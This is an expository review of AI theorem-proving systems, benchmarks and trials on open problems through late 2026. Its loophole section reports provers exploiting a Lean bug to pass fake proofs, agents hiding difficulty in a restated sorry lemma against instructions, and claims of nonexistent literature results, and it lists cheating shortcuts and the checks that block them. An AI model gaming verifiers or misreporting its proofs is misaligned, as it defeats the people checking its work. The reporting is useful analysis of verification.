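Splitting a proof into steps can greatly reduce the number of tries a model needs. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,024 tries, almost the same q as in the table. If the model can work on the steps separately, each takes two tries on average, so about 20 short tries replace about 1,000 long ones. This saving depends on checking each step separately, which the kernel can do for a lemma just as it does for the whole theorem.

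DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides a proof into parts before trying to prove them. According to lecture slides from Harvard, a large reasoning model writes a Lean skeleton with a `sorry` at each gap, and a much smaller model trained for Lean fills the gaps. One resulting proof, for a 1992 olympiad problem, is about 280 lines long. Jiang and colleagues add that DeepSeek also trained on proofs built this way before reinforcement learning began.

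MechMath, the system built by Qiu and colleagues, breaks a proof into lemmas only after finding where it fails. It first writes a proof in ordinary language and revises it until a checking model has approved it three times. It then translates the proof into Lean and tries to repair any errors. If some remain after several rounds, a program replaces the innermost faulty block with `sorry` and recompiles, since removing one mistake can also clear later errors that it caused. The program repeats this until the file compiles. Each remaining `sorry` becomes a separate lemma, stripped of irrelevant assumptions, and goes through the whole process again. This preserves the parts that already worked.

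MechMath solved eleven of the twelve Putnam problems at an average cost of $18.50, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models that had failed on all twelve when working alone. Some of the improvement may come from extra computing, because the two approaches weren't given the same amount. Jiang and colleagues warn that this problem is common when judging such systems. Still, if the model had almost no chance of writing a complete proof in a single attempt, making more such attempts would not have been a practical alternative.

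Splitting a theorem into lemmas badly can make a proof harder to find, because a lemma may be false or as hard to prove as the original theorem. MechMath has a model look for obvious counterexamples to a lemma before trying to prove it, and it abandons a split that produces the same lemma again.

### Agents with a shared record

Newer systems use general-purpose models as *agents*, which can run programs, edit files and decide what to do next. The simplest agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested starts with a Lean file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It edits the file, reads Lean's output and edits again. If a session ends without a finished proof, the agent leaves a comment in the file about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. Several copies of the agent can work in parallel without communicating.

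The full version of the system adds a shared database of unfinished proofs. Because the kernel can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success, a cheaper model ranks them for clarity, plausibility and novelty, and the system converts the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. Agents usually continue from highly rated proofs but sometimes try neglected ones. A second database records every lemma that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so that agents don't repeat the work.

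Tsoukalas and colleagues first ran the full version, which solved nine of Erdős's open problems. They then ran the simple agent on those nine, and it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others they compared. The test slightly favored the full version because it covered only problems that version had already solved.

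Adamczewski went further, giving models little more than a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. The best of them solved over three times as many sequence conjectures as DeepMind's full version had, at a similar cost per solution. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent design made a difference. The models were two or three months newer than the one DeepMind used, so the comparison doesn't show that simplicity itself helped, but it suggests that a better model can make a complicated search design unnecessary within a few months.

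Formalizing a whole paper requires hundreds of definitions and lemmas to fit together. A small change to one definition can invalidate proofs elsewhere, and an agent that works for many hours may start proving lemmas that are correct but irrelevant. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles these problems with a *blueprint*, a single Lean file that states every lemma in both Lean and ordinary language and records its dependencies and whether it has been proved. One agent writes the blueprint, another compares its main theorems with the paper, and many work in parallel on lemmas whose dependencies already have proofs. A fourth kind of agent repairs faults that affect several lemmas. No agent approves its own work. The system proved 258 lemmas and theorems from two research papers, while a commercial agent working alone failed on both papers after tens of hours.

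To avoid wasted effort, the system in *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed split of a theorem into lemmas before its agents start on the lemmas. One agent must prove in Lean that the lemmas together imply the theorem. The system also saves notes on failed attempts so that other agents don't repeat them. Its largest proof, about how long a random logic puzzle stays solvable as clauses are added, needed 108 supporting results. Some lemmas the system proved turned out to be unnecessary, which wasted computing but didn't invalidate any proofs.

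### Proofs in ordinary language first

Many of the strongest results began as proofs in ordinary language rather than in Lean. A general model can write such a proof as a mathematician would and leave formalization for later. Most of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 were written this way. Chen and colleagues found that 22 of the 121 theoretical computer science problems in that release had no complete Lean verification.

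Systems that work in ordinary language need another way to catch errors. Typically one model writes a proof, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Some also keep a shared record of established claims, and add a claim when a model judges it correct. Relying on a model's judgement becomes risky as proofs get longer. If the reviewing model is right about each lemma 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, a proof with 108 lemmas has only a 34% chance of being right throughout.

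Progress in finding proofs evidently did not require formal checking. Google DeepMind was already testing a system that needed no formal translation at the 2024 olympiad, and general models reached gold-medal standard in ordinary language a year later. Requiring Lean can even hold a system back. Adamczewski notes that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, and that some conjectures need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. The successes of Tsoukalas and colleagues came mostly in areas that Mathlib covers well.

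Their experiments also suggest that most of the ability came from the general model. Used alone, AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems, though it had trained extensively on Lean's verdicts. Two smaller general models also failed on all nine, using the same loop and checker as the larger model that succeeded. But none of these tests ran the successful model without Lean, so they don't show how well it would have done without the error messages. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute part of its success to those messages.

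Verifiable rewards don't require Lean. A program can mark an ordinary-language solution by comparing its final number with a known answer, and developers have used such rewards to train general models. The program checks only the answer, so a model can earn the reward with faulty reasoning, but the method works for millions of exercises. Automatic marking of some kind was probably important to the progress of general models, though companies publish too little about their training to show how much of it involved formal proofs.

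Formal checking has been most clearly useful for confirming results, and a weaker model than the one that found the proof can do it. Chen and colleagues used models from DeepSeek to complete Lean proofs for three of OpenAI's computer science problems, partly by building on Lean files that OpenAI had released. In one case, though, the Lean proof is valid but does not confirm the full result, because it covers only number systems of "characteristic zero", such as the fractions. The full result concerns systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0.

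### How systems exploit loopholes

A system rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for fake proofs that get accepted. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug affected `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a theorem that fits the goal. The tactic could report success when the kernel had not properly checked the result, and without the usual warning about `sorry`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. DeepSeek's researchers had reported that the smaller version of the model exploited it.

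Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every loophole, but the sampling formula shows why the danger is real. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole, 5,000 attempts have a 39% chance of finding it at least once. During training, the reward then makes the model more likely to use the loophole again.

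AI systems can also take shortcuts that don't depend on a bug. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts at Erdős problems, they often found that the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. The agent did this even when instructed not to. In other attempts, it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result from the literature, but no such result existed.

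Neither kind of file can pass a strict final check. Both Tsoukalas and colleagues and Adamczewski used a program called SafeVerify, which does much the same job as comparator. Adamczewski also isolated the agent's computer from the ones that compile and judge its proof. Together these measures block several kinds of cheating:

| Shortcut | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Leaving a lemma as `sorry` or declaring it as an axiom | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
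| Changing the theorem, or a definition it depends on | The checker compares both with its own clean copy |
| Tampering with Lean or Mathlib | Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's computer, and a clean copy of Lean compiles it |
| Inserting a result that the kernel never checked | The checker runs every submitted result through a fresh kernel |
| Relying on compiled code to vouch for a calculation | This adds an axiom, which the checker rejects |

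A clean copy of the theorem doesn't help if the copy is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a competition problem whose formal assumptions contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed from them. Two of Lean's conventions can also change what a formula means without anyone noticing. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero.

The wording of the original problem can also be ambiguous. Two of the Erdős problems that DeepMind's system worked on concern the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. The formal versions used *natural density*, the value this share approaches as one counts higher. For some sets the share never settles on a value, so a claim about natural density can fail for a reason that has little to do with the question. The system found proofs under this reading.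 The researchers then changed one statement to use *lower density* and the other to use *upper density*, which are both defined even when the share keeps fluctuating. The system solved those versions as well.

Some mistranslations are easy to catch automatically. For the sequence conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. This would expose a sequence that starts in the wrong place, but not a mistake in translating the conjecture itself.

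Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, one of which asks whether two families of functions are the same. DeepMind's system solved a version in which the functions take real values. Green then explained that he had meant complex values. The researchers used numerical calculations to find a possible counterexample to that version and stated it in Lean. The system then proved that the counterexample worked.

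## Results in olympiads and on benchmarks

Problems that people have already solved give the cleanest measure of how well AI systems write proofs, because someone can mark the answers. The best-known source is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the world's strongest school students attempt six new problems every July. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. A model that attempts the problems straight after the contest can't have seen their solutions in training.

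### Three olympiads

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and its geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved four problems and scored zero on the other two, both in combinatorics. As Jiang and colleagues point out, experts had first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them. The result showed that a machine could find olympiad-level proofs, but not that it could do so under exam conditions.

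General models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). The models read the problems in ordinary language, wrote their proofs in prose and kept to the students' time limit. OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs, while the olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. The models did not have the same resources as the students, since a company can run many copies of a model at once.

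Formal provers did about as well that year. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, sketches lemmas in ordinary language before searching for Lean proofs, and has a separate solver for geometry. It solved five of the six problems. So did Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, though it finished one of them after the contest's deadline. All four systems failed on Problem 6, which involves covering a grid with rectangular tiles. The formal provers therefore scored no higher than the other two systems, but their Lean proofs could be verified without a human reading them.

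AI models first achieved perfect scores at the olympiad in 2026. Chen reports one by a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, and *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (Al-Bilad, 2026) reports another by a model from Huawei. Two years after AlphaProof's silver medal, olympiad scores no longer distinguished the best systems.

### Competition problems already in Lean

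Formal provers have their own standard tests, of which miniF2F is the most widely used. It has 244 test problems from competitions and courses, already stated in a formal language. Jiang and colleagues list the published scores, including these:

| Date | System | Score | Search per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Proof Artifact Co-training | 29.2% | 8 searches |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 searches |
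| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 searches of 6,400 generations each |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Repeated refinement, with no fixed total |

Seed-Prover missed one problem, so miniF2F has had almost nothing left to measure since the summer of 2025.

Some of the rise came from using more computation, since the same model can score very poorly with eight attempts and very well with 8,192. Jiang and colleagues decline to treat their list as a ranking for this reason, and because the systems used different versions of Lean and of the problems.

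miniF2F is also easier than the competitions it draws on. Solutions to many of its problems have been online for years, so a model may have read them in training. Where a competition asks for a number, the Lean version usually gives that number and asks only for a proof that it is right. And someone else has already done the translation.

PutnamBench is a harder benchmark of 640 theorems from past Putnam competitions. ByteDance reported proving about half of them with Seed-Prover in July 2025 and 88% with version 1.5 that December. On the 2025 Putnam, the latest with results, Seed-Prover 1.5 proved eleven of the twelve problems within nine hours, while students get six hours. MechMath, the system that breaks failed proofs into lemmas, later reached the same score.

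### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because older tests were becoming too easy for models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write 300 original problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to questions a doctoral student might explore. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private to prevent leaks. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number or a formula. The first models tested solved under 2% of the problems. Tao thought that the hardest tier might remain too difficult for AI for several years, according to the Chinese technology writer henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

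In July 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems to its FrontierMath benchmark. Most of the contributors were professors and postdocs, who typically spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into one question. The best score at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% later that year, and in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

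The first and last of those scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in the top tier in June and removed 7, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model could have lost marks for a right answer to a faulty problem, so the early scores were probably a little low. But the errors explain very little of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on those 19 problems, the other 31 were sound, and the best model at launch solved only two or three.

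OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions when GPT-5 Pro was tested, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-back group. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, most of the solved problems should have come from the 28. The result suggests that it didn't, though eight problems are too few to be sure. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% would fit 40 correct answers out of 41, the number left after seven of the 48 problems were removed. If that is how the score was calculated, it covers the held-back problems too.

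Checking only the final answer has another weakness, because a model can sometimes compute a few cases, spot a pattern and guess. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. That is reassuring about his problem, but correct answers to the others count toward the score even without a proof.

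### First Proof

Testing whether a model can write a research proof requires questions without published answers and experts to read the model's proofs. First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians started in February 2026, provides both. The paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal question as one that came up in a mathematician's own research and that the mathematician has solved, but whose solution is not yet online. A model can then search the literature freely without finding the answer.

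The first ten questions were a trial run. Anyone could work on them for about a week before the organisers released the solutions. Nobody formally graded the submissions or verified how much human help went into them. Castelvecchi reports that only one came with a Lean proof, and that three months later it was still unclear whether some of the others were right.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Each had 24 hours for ten problems, with one attempt and no human input. At least two specialists reviewed every solution without knowing which system had written it, and the organisers then gave it one of four verdicts, from "essentially flawless" to "reject". The companies' usual models had failed on all ten problems in preliminary tests limited to 30 minutes, so the set was probably weighted towards problems that are hard for AI. Only publicly available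 models could take part, which excluded Aletheia, Google's specialised mathematics system, as Wang (2026) notes in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, a *harness* (software that calls models many times to draft, criticise and revise an answer). Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with "six or seven" problems, and the organisers' later figures imply seven, compared with five for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own.

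The individual problems are more informative than the totals. Problem 5 asked whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Its three authors had needed four to five weeks to solve it, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Problem 4, on how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas, had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made real progress on it. The time a person needs to solve a problem is evidently a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, not necessarily harder.

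Problem 2 supports that explanation. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently solved a famous problem about how short a paper Möbius band can be, after working on it on and off for about four years. For First Proof, he posed a variant that the published theorem doesn't directly cover. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof. ProofCouncil followed that proof line by line in places and kept the point labels from its diagrams, but didn't cite the paper. The organisers remark that a human author who did this would have been accused of plagiarism. Recognising that an old argument can work in a new setting is a research skill, but these solutions are no evidence that the systems could have found the argument themselves.

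On Problem 3, the authors and ProofCouncil each found part of the answer. The problem involves coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the heads have a chance of at least p of weighing at least p in total. The authors proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using partial results on a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed the link to the conjecture, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … and p = 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, …, and found counterexamples for every other p between 1/3 and 1. The referees judged this work correct and partly new, which no automatic marking scheme could have done.

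Referees also found that the systems tended to work through the routine steps in great detail but cover the hardest one only briefly, which makes such proofs tiring to check. For that step, the systems sometimes appealed to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

### The third round

In October 2026 the organisers changed the marking. Thirty experts gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A blank scored zero, but a wrong proof could score below zero, which penalised a system for wasting a referee's time. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which allowed for small errors that a reader could easily fix. The problems also had longer human proofs, of up to 12 pages instead of 8. Each system again had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists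 the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records which systems could search the web.

| System | Models used | Web search | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, called once per problem | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
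| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five and got three of the other five right. Humanize was the only entrant built on an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, and all of its solutions had major errors. The referees generally thought Humanize was weaker than the leading model of December 2025.

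ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but on ten problems that is weak evidence of improvement. A system that could solve 80% of all such problems would get seven or fewer right in about a third of rounds, and nine or more in over a third. Stronger evidence is that the gains came on longer problems and match the jump on FrontierMath over the same months.

First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, at about $5 each, while ProofCouncil spent about $925 more for each additional problem it solved. Even $1,888 is far less than ten mathematicians' time would cost, but the organisers worry that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. A more elaborate system does not always do better, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems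 than the model alone.

The solutions scored much higher for correctness than for citations or exposition. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average marks for exposition, although four got full marks. A kernel would accept a correct proof however badly it was written, but a mathematician who wants to reuse its ideas first has to work out what they are. On this evidence, a person would have to rewrite many of these proofs before others could build on them.

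### Problems chosen because they have answers

All of these tests depend on someone having found a good question first. First Proof's organisers acknowledge that their experiment covers the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the concepts are already in place. They give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, on how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman's proof depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on Richard Hamilton's equations for how such objects change. A test of the last step alone, with the finished framework supplied, would have missed what Thurston and Hamilton did. In June the organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

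This is a serious gap, but the scores still matter. Mathematicians spend much of their time proving lemmas, like many of First Proof's first questions, and a tool that can do this overnight for a few dollars would change how they work even if it never produced an original idea. The tests can't show whether AI would also come up with the larger paper that the lemma belongs to.

Olympiad and benchmark problems also lack some of the uncertainty of research. First Proof's problems have solutions of a known maximum length, and people check beforehand that the statements make sense. Someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether the claim is true, whether current methods can settle it, or when to give up.

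FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's newest test, consists of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 (Burnham, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Thomas Bloom selected the problems, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, solved two. The drop exaggerates how much harder open problems are in general, because the selection left out every Erdős problem that AI had already solved by August. Still, a mathematician who settled either of the two could have published the result.

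## Trials on hundreds of open problems

GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems, but this result is unusually informative because it includes the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed the test partly in response to Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published AI solutions to ten problems that had seen no real progress for a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be extraordinary, but ten from 10,000 would put the real cost of each solution at about $2 million.

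### Erdős problems

In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported running the full version of their system on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public library of unsolved problems written in Lean. Google DeepMind maintains the library, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents as an evolving benchmark. The team stopped each search after 3,000 sessions if it had found nothing. The system settled nine of the statements, or 2.5%, and experts on the team confirmed that each of the nine matched the original question.

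One of the nine, open since 1996, concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and set B contains those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far you count. The system proved that they do not. There are enough pairs to make a fixed share plausible, but both sets have large gaps, which sometimes line up. For example, the largest number in A below 3⁵ = 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 4⁴ = 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 206 and 243. The proof uses larger powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and repeats the argument at many scales until the share is as close to zero as one likes.

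The 2.5% is the share of the 353 statements that were solved, and some of those statements are parts or variants of the same problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine solved statements belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two are still open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

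Each success cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the 344 searches that failed. AlphaProof, one component of the system, cost about $60 per problem. If it cost as much on the failures, its total was about $21,000, or over $2,300 per solved statement, excluding the cost of the language models.

The basic agent later solved the same nine statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it 100 times on each, and another 100 times with AlphaProof's help. AlphaProof made it more efficient on two of the nine. They had chosen the full version for the trial because simple agents did poorly on competition problems at the planning stage, but the underlying models then improved. Nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344 statements, so its success rate on the whole set is unknown.

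FrontierMath Erdős is a harder test by design. Bloom chose its problems from the 652 still open on his website, taking only those whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Five models each got one attempt per problem with a budget of $300, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any. At its success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, and Burnham puts the cost of reaching all five solutions at over $220,000. One of the three is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form one such set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is never less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra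 disproved this by showing how to build, for any fraction, a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ, though its proof doesn't establish how big n has to be. It succeeded in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384.

Repeated attempts show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, but 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. If those 172 attempts had averaged a 10% chance of success, about 17 should have succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom infer that spending more would produce more solutions, since two of the five problems were solved in only one attempt out of three. They are right, but on this evidence the next few solutions would be expensive.

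### Conjectures about whole-number sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues took the problems for their second trial from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, whose entries often include conjectures. They started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. They dropped eight for technical reasons, and the system proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%. A manual review found that all 44 were correctly stated and previously unproved.

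The 9% figure can't be generalized to all open problems, because Gemini had picked conjectures that looked provable and most had probably attracted little effort. Adamczewski found that one prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them, and that for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

The rate was also outdated within months. With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the same 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. This is one of the few fair comparisons between trials because the problems are the same, although the agents also differed.

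Failed attempts account for most of the cost here too. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved, but if each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

### Searching for better examples

Solving some open problems requires finding an object, such as a better algorithm or a curve with an unusual property, rather than writing a proof. A program can score each candidate, so an AI system gets useful feedback even when a candidate doesn't solve the problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, uses Gemini to write programs that produce candidates, scores the results, and keeps varying the most promising programs.

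A team that included Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases (34%), matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two, often in fields it didn't know well.

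A better example sets a new record but doesn't prove that no better one exists, so most of the 23 questions presumably stayed open, and the 34% is not a solution rate. The 36 matches are harder to interpret. Burtsev and colleagues describe them as rediscoveries, but Gemini may have been trained on some of the published solutions.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank has a longer history. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b (with a minor restriction on a and b), and mathematicians want to find its solutions in fractions. One solution of y² = x³ − 2 is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution, and drawing more lines gives infinitely many. The *rank* is the number of independent starting points you need to generate all the solutions, apart from a finite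 number of special ones. This curve needs one, so its rank is 1. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1.

In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in eighteen years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* records that a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on August 20, 2026, and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Both are credited to an internal Anthropic model, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, contrasts the model's few days with the years mathematicians had spent. A program can easily check the first of these results by confirming that 30 listed points lie on the curve and are independent.

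In November, however, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, presented the race for such curves as evidence of AI's current limits. There are good reasons for caution about the record. Epoch AI classes the problem as only "moderately interesting" and the solution as joint work by people and AI. It had hoped that any AI solution would come from a useful new idea, and a new record doesn't by itself show that there was one. A curve of rank 31 also proves only that ranks go at least that high. Settling whether they have an upper limit takes a proof, and finding more record curves isn't partial progress towards one.

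### Solutions that already existed

A list of open problems can include some that have already been solved. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle formalized them in Lean, which checks whether a proof is correct but not whether the result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them, Problem 397, was a question on the 2012 test that selects China's olympiad team. Another, Problem 728, was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

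In Google DeepMind's case study of "semi-autonomous" discovery with Gemini, reviewers marked 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and judged only 6.5%, or 13, "meaningfully correct", according to Zhang and colleagues. Google DeepMind reported four Erdős problems as solved autonomously in December 2025. If those four are among the 13, at most nine of the 13 can already have been in the literature. Zhang and colleagues argue that formal proofs close the gap between candidates and correct solutions. With formal proofs, the reviewers would not have had to check faulty arguments, but someone would still have had to search the literature to see whether the remaining solutions were new.

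Finding a forgotten proof is useful because it saves others from looking for it, but it is weak evidence that a system can discover anything. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes Erdős problems as a showcase for AI as a "mathematical search engine". Most solutions fall between copying a known proof and inventing a new method, which makes it hard to separate search from discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. They except three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of that standard by August 2026.

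### OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026

OpenAI's October release is by far the largest of these trials. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 research problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was one exception to the standard procedure.

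Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release during its first four days and reported the results in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The shares below come from that paper, and the numbers marked "about" are calculated from those shares.

| Status on October 10 | Share of the 372 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI claims a full solution | 63% | about 234 |
| OpenAI claims special cases only | 27% | about 100 |
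| Complete Lean proof | 42% | about 156 |
| Result is a counterexample | 21% | 78 |
| Repaired after release | 4% | 14 |
| Withdrawn | 1% | 3 |

The headline figure of 372 includes at least 100 problems that OpenAI's model only partly solved. Solving a special case can be a major advance, but it leaves the original question open.

Three withdrawals seem very few for 722 papers, but readers had only four days to find more mistakes. Leech and colleagues regard 14 repairs as normal for mathematics at this level. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Even the 42% should be read with care, because when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

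The results also depend on one another, so a single mistake could invalidate several. One of the most important papers gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time either.

OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. It published the number of problems attempted, an estimate of the computing power used, many Lean files, and a procedure for revising papers. But it gave the prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. It kept the model private, so outsiders could not rerun the trial.

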